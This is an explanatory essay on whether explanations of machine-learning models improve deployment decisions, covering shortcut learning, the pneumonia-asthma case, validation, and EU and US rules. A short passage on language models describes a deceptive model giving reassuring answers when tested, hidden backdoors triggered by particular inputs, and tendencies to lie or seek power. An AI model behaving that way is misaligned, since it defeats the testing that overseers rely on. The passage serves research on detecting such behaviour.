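# Explainable AI and human decisions about deploying models: the expectation and the evidence

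## What explanations are and which decisions they are meant to inform

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that produces explanations of models. An explanation is information meant to tell a person why a model gave an output or how it behaves in general. For example, a bank's loan model might come with a list of the facts about an applicant that counted most, and a program that reads X-rays might mark the part of the image behind its finding. One reason researchers build such tools is the hope that explanations will help people make better-informed decisions about using and deploying AI models. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) describes this hope and adds that only careful evaluation can show whether explanations fulfil it. The hope covers many kinds of explanation and several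 kinds of decision, and the people who decide differ widely in what they know about the model.

### What test accuracy measures and what it can hide

A model is a program that turns an input into an output, such as a photograph into the word "cow", a loan application into a risk of default, or a question into an answer. Developers choose a general form for the rule connecting the two, and a training procedure, rather than a person, adjusts the numbers in it until the outputs fit a large set of examples. If the form is small, a person can read the finished rule. A large neural network, which consists of many layers of simple calculations, has millions or billions of these numbers, and a person learns almost nothing by reading them.

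So developers test the model by its outputs. They set aside a random part of the data before training, then measure the share of those unseen examples the trained model gets right, called the held-out test accuracy. This catches models that have merely memorised their training examples. But Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a random split makes the held-out examples resemble the training examples in every respect, including their quirks.

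In a toy example, researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All three pass the held-out test because the held-out pictures follow the same pattern. The network had learned to use position, and its performance fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around. More test pictures with the original layout would not have revealed this reliance on position.

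In that example, position is a spurious correlation, meaning a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not where the model will be used. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses this term for patterns in the data and calls such a pattern a "shortcut" when a model bases its outputs on it. The distinction is useful because a model can ignore a spurious correlation in its dataset, and test accuracy alone will not show whether it does. Geirhos and colleagues collected real-world cases. Image classifiers recognised cows on grass but failed on cows at the beach. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital from signs such as a metal token in the image, and it based its predictions largely on that hospital's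 pneumonia rate.

Those were image models from before 2020, but newer models have the same problem. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that language models can tie a sentence pattern to a subject. One model answered "France" even to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". Their stronger evidence comes from a controlled experiment, in which they trained versions of OLMo-2, an open language model, on data where each type of fact had its own sentence pattern. Scrambled wording mostly did break these models' answers, but they scored between 0.90 and 0.93 when antonyms reversed the meaning of the prompts, about the same as with synonyms. When the researchers put the same facts into a pattern from another subject, the largest model's score dropped from 0.94 to 0.40. If it had simply memorised the facts, the change of pattern should have made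 little difference. Models that read both images and text have the same weakness. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports tests of 15 of them on 124 spurious patterns, which even the best models of the time often relied on.

Reviewers can catch a shortcut by testing the model on data that differ from the training data in the relevant way, but they first have to guess what that difference is. An explanation might reveal the shortcut without such a test. If reviewers could see that the pneumonia detector depended on a metal token, they would not need data from another hospital to find the fault.

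### Kinds of explanation

The simplest arrangement is to use a model that needs no separate explanation. An interpretable model is simple enough in form that people can read its workings directly. A short scoring rule is one: so many points for age, so many for blood pressure, treat above a total of five. A decision tree with a handful of yes-or-no branches is another. The generalized additive model allows more flexibility. It has the form

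y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

where y is the prediction, β₀ a fixed starting value, each x one feature of the input (a feature is a single measured property) and each f a curve for that feature alone. To price a house, such a model reads one value off the curve for floor area, another off the curve for the building's age, and so on, and adds them up. Anyone can look at the curves, and a price that falls as floor area grows would stand out at once. Size matters here as much as form, since nobody can take in a tree with ten thousand branches.

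Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) hold in *Position* that interpretable models are preferable where feasible, but nobody knows how to build interpretable versions of large language models and many other modern systems. The only option left is a post-hoc explanation, which developers compute after training for a model that people cannot read directly.

The most common post-hoc explanation is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a score for its contribution to an output. For a prediction about one house, the lot size and the number of rooms might get high scores and the distance to a school a low one. LIME and SHAP, the two best-known techniques, compute these scores by varying the input and measuring how the output changes. A saliency map is a feature attribution for images. It highlights the regions said to have influenced the output, so a map for a bus detector should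 highlight the bus and not the road.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. In the standard example, a rejected applicant learns that the loan would have been granted if their income had been $10,000 higher. Example-based explanations present other cases. For instance, a system that predicts a house's price might also show similar houses and their sale prices, leaving the reader to make the comparison.

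Explanations of neural networks can also come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations with the aim of describing them in terms people understand. For example, a researcher might find a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever a text concerns a particular city, then suppress it to see what happens to the output. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that splits the first network's activity into many separate patterns, which people then try to label. Language models can also write out reasoning before an answer. Some researchers count that text as an explanation, though it may not match the computation that produced the answer.

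The types of explanation most studied in research differ from those most used in practice. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 31% were about concept-based explanations (a group that includes sparse autoencoders), 19% about mechanistic interpretability, and 18% about feature attribution or saliency maps. But of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 70.6% said they had used feature attribution in a recent project, in 16 different versions. The sample is small and probably leans towards people who like these tools. Still, an explanation used at work today is most likely to be a list of scored features.

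Any of these explanations can be local or global. A local explanation concerns one output, such as the model's decision on one applicant or its reading of one scan. A global explanation concerns the whole model, as the curves of a generalized additive model do. The difference matters a great deal for decisions about release, because someone who approves a model on the basis of twenty local explanations is generalising from a sample of twenty. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations and found that those using explanations mostly gave local ones to engineers, who used them to check models before deployment. None of the interviewees reported a global technique in deployment.

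An explanation can also be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computes, and a persuasive saliency map may not be very faithful. Faithfulness is distinct from a person's understanding of the model, which researchers often measure as simulatability, or how well the person can predict the model's output on new inputs.

Researchers use these terms less consistently than the definitions suggest. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) notes that some separate "interpretability" from "explainability" while others use the words interchangeably. Of 15 practitioners and researchers asked about this in interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 treated the terms as the same. Those who separate them do so in different ways. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models that are readable by design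 and "explainable" for black boxes with an explanation added afterwards. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) instead links interpretability to how a model reached a decision and explainability to why. Calling a product "interpretable" may therefore mean that people can read the model itself, or only that it comes with an explanatory chart.

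### The decisions and the people who make them

A deployment decision is a choice about a whole model: which candidate to use, whether to release it, what to repair first, or where to restrict it. A reliance decision is a choice about whether to follow the output of a deployed model in a single case. A hospital makes deployment decisions when it buys a sepsis alarm and when it switches the alarm off on the children's ward. A nurse makes a reliance decision each time the alarm sounds.

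Developers make the earliest choices. They train several candidate models, pick one, and fix what they can. They have access to the training data, the code, the test scores, and any explanations they choose to compute. But Paterakis and colleagues observe that developers often lack knowledge of the setting in which the model will be used. For example, an engineer who doesn't know that a certain scanner marks the corner of its images won't understand why an explanation highlights that corner.

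A reviewer then decides whether to approve the model or withhold it. In the financial firms that Bhatt and colleagues describe, internal risk and legal teams must audit every model before it goes into use, and the firms hope to use explanations to judge whether a model is sound. Reviewers depend largely on what the developers give them, and Paterakis and colleagues trace much of the trouble to this hand-off. Engineers deliver a ranked list of influential variables and think they have explained the model, but the list leaves out what the recipients want to know: why one variable outranks another, what a feasible change would do to the prediction, and whether the data hold up under all operating conditions.

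A buyer, such as a hospital or an employer, chooses between finished products and decides where in the organisation to allow them. Buyers usually see the seller's documentation and perhaps the results of a trial on their own cases, but rarely the training data. A regulator can forbid or restrict a model across a whole market, and sees the information that the law entitles it to demand.

Professional users, such as doctors, loan officers and content moderators, decide case by case. They see the patient or the file, often including facts the model was not given, along with the model's output and possibly a local explanation. They usually do not see the model's record over thousands of other cases. They can err by following the model when it is wrong, which is called over-reliance, or by overruling it when it is right. Designers hope to produce calibrated trust, meaning confidence in a model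 that rises and falls with how good the model is.

These decisions probably call for different explanations. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) sorted the uses of explanations into six: improving a model, assessing what it can do, supporting a decision, adapting how one controls the model, learning about the subject, and auditing. They then asked 35 specialists and 32 lay investors to rate, on a five-point scale, how important various qualities of an explanation are for each use. Completeness, or covering everything the model takes into account, averaged 4.28 for auditing but only 3.34 for supporting a decision. For assessing what a model can do, ease of understanding was rated slightly higher than faithfulness. These ratings are opinions about what would help, from people who did not have to make the decisions, but they suggest that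 an explanation that suits a nurse may not suit an auditor.

Experiments have concentrated on decisions about whether to rely on a model in a single case. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of the experimental literature, found that studies commonly show participants one case at a time and ask for a decision with the model's help, and that information about the model as a whole gets less attention. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán et al., 2025) found a similar pattern when it sorted 82 user studies by the six uses above, sometimes putting a study under more than one. Fifty concerned decision support, 24 concerned assessing a model's capabilities, three concerned improving a model, and one concerned auditing. The imbalance may be larger in medicine than elsewhere, because medical researchers mostly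 recruit clinicians, who routinely make reliance decisions.

Experiments with people are scarce. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on the subject and could confirm a human evaluation in 128, or 0.7%. That figure is surely too low, because they looked only at papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned testing with people. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who used more than keywords to classify papers, put the share at 11% in their conference sample. By either estimate, most explanation methods are published without a reported test of whether they help people do anything. Of the practitioners Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 52.9% named debugging models as a goal of their explanations, but almost none of the medical studies concern that use.

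## Why researchers and developers expect explanations to improve decisions

### The pneumonia models

Many arguments for explanation go back to models from the mid-1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project. Researchers at several institutions wanted to help doctors admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and also safer for those patients. They trained several kinds of model on data from past patients and hoped to test one in a clinical trial.

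The neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On a second dataset the networks led by only about 0.02.

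Another candidate was a system that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate, but the researchers could read its rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team showed this rule to the project's doctors, who thought it probably reflected a true pattern in the data. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so they had admitted these patients at once, often to intensive care. People with asthma also watch their breathing and probably sought help sooner. The prompt, aggressive treatment worked so well that patients with asthma died less often than other patients.

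The pattern was dangerous because patients with low scores would have been treated at home. A model that had learned it might have denied asthmatic patients the care that had kept their death rate low. Caruana points out that an insurer estimating next year's costs would have wanted to keep the pattern, because it makes forecasts of who will survive more accurate.

The team chose to use logistic regression instead of the neural networks. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could change that weight to zero or make it positive. They could also have fixed the asthma problem in a network, for example by retraining it without asthmatic patients. But they worried about patterns nobody had found. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive care, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and the team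 would have had no way of noticing.

The researchers inferred that the neural networks must have learned the asthma pattern, since a less accurate method had found it in the same data. The inference is reasonable, but nobody saw the pattern in a network, and the evidence that kept the networks out of the trial came from a different model.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset, which covers 14,199 patients, with a generalized additive model that also allows for pairs of features:

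log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability of death, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for two features together. The left-hand side is the log odds of death, which each term raises or lowers. A patient at the average risk of about 10% starts near −2.2. A fever above 41.5°C adds one point, which raises the risk to about 23%. The finished model had 46 single-feature terms and 10 pairs, few enough for an expert to look through. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), so the researchers lost no accuracy by using a readable model on this problem.

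The new model had also learned the asthma pattern. It predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain too, which the 1990s team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, early and aggressive care. In his 2017 account, Caruana lists heart disease alongside chest pain and says the old rule learner had produced no rules about either. Someone who used those rules to check the neural network would have found the asthma problem but missed others like it.

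Interpreting a readable curve still takes a lot of judgement. In the age curve, risk jumps at 67 and again at 86, then seems to fall after 100. The first jump might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance. The second might mean that doctors treat the very old differently, or it might be noise. Caruana and colleagues think the fall after 100 is probably due to having so few patients that old. But *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which describes a tool for editing such models, reports that physicians feared the fall could deprive very old patients of care they need.

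The right repair is also debatable. Setting the asthma term to zero treats asthmatic patients as average, which *Interpretability, Then What?* calls a conservative edit because their true risk may be above average. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding the missing information about care and retraining, after which the model would probably show asthma raising the risk. Caruana warns against deleting such variables from the data and prefers to edit what the model learned from them. When developers remove a feature, the terms for related features change, so some of the pattern can remain where it is harder to see.

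*Interpretable machine learning* (2019), a widely read overview of the field, concludes from this case that without interpretation, doctors using the model would have given asthmatic patients lower priority for hospital care, and more of them would have died. That prediction is plausible, but no trial tested it. Readable rules did change a deployment decision in this case, but nobody measured whether patients did better as a result.

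The pneumonia case also involved interpretable models rather than post-hoc explanations. Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should use models people can read wherever the stakes are high. She worries that research on explaining black boxes has drifted away from real problems. Anyone who cites the pneumonia models in support of saliency maps or feature scores also needs to argue that a computed explanation can do for a black box what reading the rules did in this case.

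### Why developers want reasons as well as test scores

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue that explanations help people decide whether to trust a model, and they introduce LIME, a feature-attribution technique. They distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. To help people judge a single prediction, LIME fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour around that input. To help people judge the whole model, they propose showing a small, varied selection of predictions with their explanations, chosen to represent the model as a whole.

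Researchers and developers give two main reasons why a good test score is not enough. The first is that held-out data can share the training data's faults. In one case, the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis in both the training and held-out data. A model could score well by using the ID and then fail on new patients. Someone looking through the predictions would be unlikely to notice this, but they would notice "patient ID" near the top of a list of influential features.

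Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that sorted online newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right on 94% of held-out messages. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high scores to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Anyone with some knowledge of the two subjects can see the problem, even without technical skill. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that explanations are useful because they let people apply this kind of prior knowledge, which the test score doesn't reflect. They also ran experiments in which people used LIME to choose between models.

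The second reason is that developers often cannot measure what they care about. A website may want readers to keep coming back for years but train its recommendation model on clicks. An editor who sees that the model depends heavily on clickbait headlines can choose a slightly less accurate model that relies on them less, without waiting years to see whether readers leave.

In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim generalised this second reason, arguing that people need explanations when they cannot write down the whole goal in a form that a computer can optimise or test. If the goal is fully specified and well tested, a score is enough. But nobody can list in advance every way a medical model might be unsafe or a hiring model unfair, so people need to see the model's reasons and check them against aims they never wrote down. On this account, the pneumonia team's stated goal of accurately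 predicting death was incomplete, because they wanted to know who would die without hospital care and had no data that measured it.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, placed more weight on the user. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, trace the field's formal beginning to the agency's 2016 programme, which made users' trust its central objective. They say the programme also pushed post-hoc methods into the mainstream and left interpretable models as something of an afterthought. The argument for explanations is that an operator who sees why a system has flagged a vehicle as hostile can judge whether to act on the warning, instead of accepting or rejecting it blindly.

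That reasoning supports using explanations to calibrate trust. Increasing trust in general is riskier, because an explanation that makes every user more confident will improve decisions about good models but worsen decisions about bad ones. Afroogh and colleagues argue for distinguishing trust, a psychological state, from reliance earned by consistent and verifiable performance. They also cite a review of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021, which found that most did little to help users understand the AI.

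The newest version of the argument concerns large language models. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which develops these models and studies their internal workings. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he argues that developers cannot predict or rule out harmful behaviour in a model whose choices they cannot explain. He also argues that companies avoid using such models for some high-stakes work because nobody can set limits on their errors.

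His most distinctive point is that a model that tends to deceive might give reassuring answers when developers test it by talking to it, much as a terrorist would under direct questioning. This goes further than Ribeiro and colleagues' argument, because better test data would expose the flaw in the newsgroup classifier but may not expose a model that behaves differently during testing. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, raise a similar doubt about whether outside testing alone can find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger.

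Amodei's long-term aim is to develop something like a brain scan for models that is highly likely to find tendencies to lie or seek power, along with other weaknesses. He expects such tests to become a key part of how developers deploy the most capable models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* uses his argument to make the case for policymakers to support interpretability research.

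Tests that look inside a model aren't good enough yet either. By Amodei's figures, researchers had identified over 30 million concepts in a medium-sized commercial model, while even a small model might contain a billion or more. So they would have found about 3% of the concepts at best, and a deceptive tendency could be among the rest. In 2025 he estimated that reliable scans were five to ten years away and worried that very powerful AI would arrive first.

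### The case for validation instead

The opposing view is that people should trust a model because it has performed well in careful tests of the job it will do, whether or not anyone can explain it. The strongest examples come from medicine, where trials and experience have justified using drugs that no one could fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still use lithium to stabilise mood without being sure why it works.

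Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they expected removing as much tissue as possible to make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. Researchers had reasons to expect beta-carotene to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a large trial early because participants who took it developed more cancer and died more often than those who did not. If specialists can be wrong about treatments they have studied for years, a reviewer who finds a model's reasons sensible has learned rather little about whether the model works.

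Supporters of validation also read the pneumonia case differently. In their view, the asthma pattern correctly showed who dies under the usual care, and the mistake was to use it to predict who would die without that care. This problem goes well beyond asthma, because every patient's outcome in the data depends partly on treatment. A team that changes the asthma weight corrects the one term that looked odd but leaves the same distortion in terms that looked normal. Worse, a readable model makes it tempting to treat its curves as causes. Caruana and colleagues themselves warn against this and stress that their models capture only correlations. Supporters of validation think the better remedy is to work out which decisions the data can support, test the model on those decisions, and forbid other uses.

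Preferring readable models also means missing some cancers when a black box detects more of them than the best interpretable model. The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue statistical methods. An explanation gives such professionals more grounds to overrule a model that is right.

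Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, examine the hope that explanations will win health workers' trust and make a model's decisions transparent. They find that current techniques can fail in ways that cause problems when doctors make decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation, both internal (on held-out data from the original source) and external (on data from elsewhere), as a more direct way to achieve the same goals, and they caution against requiring explanations for clinical use. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi's research also suggests that people see explainable AI as more trustworthy even when it is less accurate. If so, explanations can worsen the match between trust and accuracy that they are supposed to improve.

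The philosopher Maya Krishnan reached a similar position in 2020 by asking what interpretability is for. She argued that people want it in order to get justified decisions or end discrimination, and that there are often other ways to achieve those goals. For example, an auditor who suspects that a lending model is unfair to women can directly compare its decisions for men and women.

### When validation data share the fault

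But a validation set can contain the same error as the training set, as it did for the pneumonia models. Slides from Brunel University (2018) reproduce the abstract of the original study, which compared eight methods on 4,352 patients held out from training. The researchers chose their main measure of error to fit the real decision, whether to treat a patient in hospital or at home. This measure could not reveal the asthma problem, because the held-out asthmatic patients had received the same prompt care as those in the training set, so scoring them as low-risk reduced a model's measured error.

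External validation would probably have missed the asthma problem too. It works well for catching faults such as the reliance of Geirhos and colleagues' pneumonia detector on a hospital-specific metal token, because another hospital's X-rays lack that token. But doctors in most hospitals treat asthmatic patients with pneumonia urgently, so data from a second hospital would most likely have shown the same pattern.

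A trial in which doctors acted on the model's scores could have exposed the danger to asthmatic patients, and supporters of validation do ask for trials that measure patients' health. But such a trial would have involved sending some asthmatic patients home and seeing what happened to them. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to alter patients' care just to collect cleaner data. The team needed to notice the danger before the trial, and they could do so because the model's rule was readable.

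By Caruana's account, the odd rule prompted the researchers to ask how the data arose, even though they worked with doctors who knew very well how they treated asthma. Supporters of validation can answer that careful thought about the data would have been enough without the rule, and perhaps it would have been. Explanations seem most useful as a source of suspicions that people can then investigate. They are much weaker as proof that a model is safe, because readers notice only what strikes them as strange. The 1990s team, for example, read the rules carefully and still did not learn about chest pain.

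For language models, the balance between testing and evidence from inside the model is less clear. If a model could detect a test and behave well during it, more tests of the same kind would add little, and evidence from inside the model would be very useful. That evidence would still need validation, because a scan that missed deception would falsely reassure people about the models that most need checking.

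### The expectation as five steps

The claim that explanations improve decisions combines several claims, and any of them can be false even if the others are true. The last two claims below are based on Orgad and colleagues, who count an insight as leading to action only if someone makes a decision they would not otherwise have made, and who ask that methods based on such insights do better than standard alternatives.

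1. **The explanation is accurate.** In other words, it is faithful to the model. The pneumonia rules passed this test for the rule-based system, because they were the system. For the neural networks they were only indirect evidence.
2. **The person understands it.** The reader takes from the explanation what it actually shows about the model. Someone who concluded from the asthma rule that asthma protects people from pneumonia would have failed at this step, and the project's doctors did not.
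3. **Confidence moves towards the model's true quality.** The aim is calibrated trust. In a reliance decision, what matters is whether the model is right in the case at hand. The pneumonia team lost confidence in the networks, probably with good reason, although nobody confirmed what the networks had learned.
4. **The decision changes.** A reviewer who understands a fault but approves the model anyway, or who would have rejected it without the explanation, has gained nothing for this decision. The pneumonia team did change course, giving up the most accurate models for one they could edit.
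5. **The result beats what other evidence would have given.** The comparison should be with the best other use of the same time and money, such as testing on another hospital's data or asking doctors which patients they treat most urgently. Nobody made that comparison for the pneumonia models, and a doctor asked that question at the start might well have named asthma.

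## What laws, regulators and standards expect from explanations

Lawmakers and regulators have issued binding rules and official guidance based on the hope that explanations improve decisions. They intend explanations to serve at least three purposes: to help people affected by a decision contest it, to help users such as nurses or loan officers oversee a system while it runs, and to help reviewers decide whether to approve a model. Overseeing a system mostly involves reliance decisions, and approving a model is a deployment decision. Contesting a decision involves neither, because the affected person does not use the model and only decides whether and how to object.

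In *Explainable machine learning for public policy*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2023) drew on more than 100 projects with governments and nonprofits. They similarly distinguish four groups: the people who build a model, the officials who adopt or audit it, the staff who act on its outputs, and the people affected. In *Explainability in AI Policies*, Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) reviewed policy documents from the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that they often rely on coarse notions of explanation. A rule that only calls for "explainability" lets a company choose which of these groups its explanations serve.

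### Contesting a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone, such as an automatic refusal of credit. The affected person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In most such cases they can also give their point of view, contest the decision, and ask for a human to step in. Lawyers argued for years about whether these rules gave people a right to an explanation.

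In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, decided that a credit agency had to explain its score even though another company had made the decision to refuse a customer. A mobile phone operator had refused the customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the agency, Dun & Bradstreet, had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

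Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this was untrue. The information she received indicated very good credit, but she had been refused on the basis of an assessment that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. The explanation was apparently unfaithful, and she could not have used it to contest the real reasons.

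An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the agency to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account. The Court of Justice instead held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form, so that CK can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, but a counterfactual explanation might if it tells her how far different data would have changed the result.

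If the agency told a customer that she would have passed had she lived at her address for two more years, she could check whether it had the right moving date. She would not learn from this whether her age had also lowered her score, so she could correct a fact more easily than challenge the criteria. The Court's requirement that people can tell which data the agency used partly addresses this problem.

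Companies may also object that the explanation would reveal a trade secret. They must then give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever it would expose a trade secret, but the Court ruled that EU law does not allow this. An official may therefore be able to check an explanation that the affected person cannot.

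The Court based its ruling on the wording and purpose of the GDPR. It reasoned that people who cannot understand the reasons for a decision cannot make full use of their right to contest it. This is plausible, but the judgment cites no study of whether people who receive such explanations are more likely to get wrong decisions reversed.

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI systems, adds a second right. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the deployer must explain to the affected person the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers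 it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 can apply even when a human made the final decision, whereas the GDPR right often does not. But the introductory recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* covers decisions based "mainly" on the system's output, a word that is not in the article itself. Deployers might use it to argue that a recruiter who glanced at a score did not rely on it enough for the right to apply. Neither the article nor this recital offers evidence that explanations lead to better challenges.

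It is unclear when people can start using this right. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, amended the EU AI Act. It postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by EU product-safety laws, such as those for medical devices. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Omnibus did not change the Act's general starting date, which was 2 August 2026.

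Read literally, Article 86 already applies, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk have been postponed. The Act also exempts most systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. For a job applicant rejected in late 2026, the right to an explanation may therefore be in force but not yet cover any system. Courts may have to decide whether the right applies.

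### Overseeing a system

According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must report how well the system works for particular groups of people.

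Much of this is the kind of evidence that supporters of validation ask for. The instructions need to describe a system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable", so Article 13 does not clearly require LIME, saliency maps or any other explanation technique. A provider could argue that good test results and a clear description of the system's limits are enough. The instructions could also help a hospital decide where to deploy a system, if the hospital sees them before buying.

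Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the provider must enable them to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available;
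- decide in any particular case not to use the system, or to override its output;
- stop the system safely.

The Omnibus postponed both articles, so providers of hiring and credit systems have until December 2027 to comply.

The article assumes that a person who understands the system and knows about automation bias will override the right outputs. It cites no evidence for this. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examined the drafting of the law and could not find out why automation bias is the only cognitive bias it names. They also see a mismatch between the causes of the bias and how the law divides responsibility. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but over-reliance also depends on the deployer's workplace. A caseworker who has five minutes per file and whose manager questions every override will probably follow the system despite the warning.

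In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published a set of guiding principles, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agencies ask manufacturers to give clear information to everyone who uses a device or is affected by it, including doctors, patients and hospital administrators. This information should cover the device's intended use, development, performance and limits, and its logic when available. The agencies expect this to help people use devices safely and notice errors or declining performance. The principles are not binding, and the agencies assert these benefits without demonstrating them. Their advice to design and test the information with its intended users is still useful, because a manufacturer that follows it would find out whether doctors misread a display.

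Explanations have more legal force under the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 US law that exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The doctor's review in effect replaces the FDA's. If doctors can't properly judge a recommendation from the reasons given, or don't have time to, patients lose the protection of FDA review with little to replace it.

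### Approving a model

US bank regulators have written in some detail about how reviewers should approve models. On 17 April 2026, three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2. Much of the literature still cites SR 11-7. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents the agencies withdrew, including 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and a handbook booklet for bank examiners.

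The guidance expects a model's developers to justify their choices to other experts, who normally validate the model before the bank first uses it. These experts need the skill to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. The guidance calls this "effective challenge", and explanation techniques cannot provide the independence or standing it needs.

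Validators check whether the model's design makes sense and compare its outputs with what later happened. They can assess the theory behind some models, but for others the agencies suggest that "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical. For a model that predicts defaults from 800 variables, a validator might look at which variables count most or compare the predictions with those of a simple scorecard. Either approach fits the guidance, so a bank can follow it without computing explanations.

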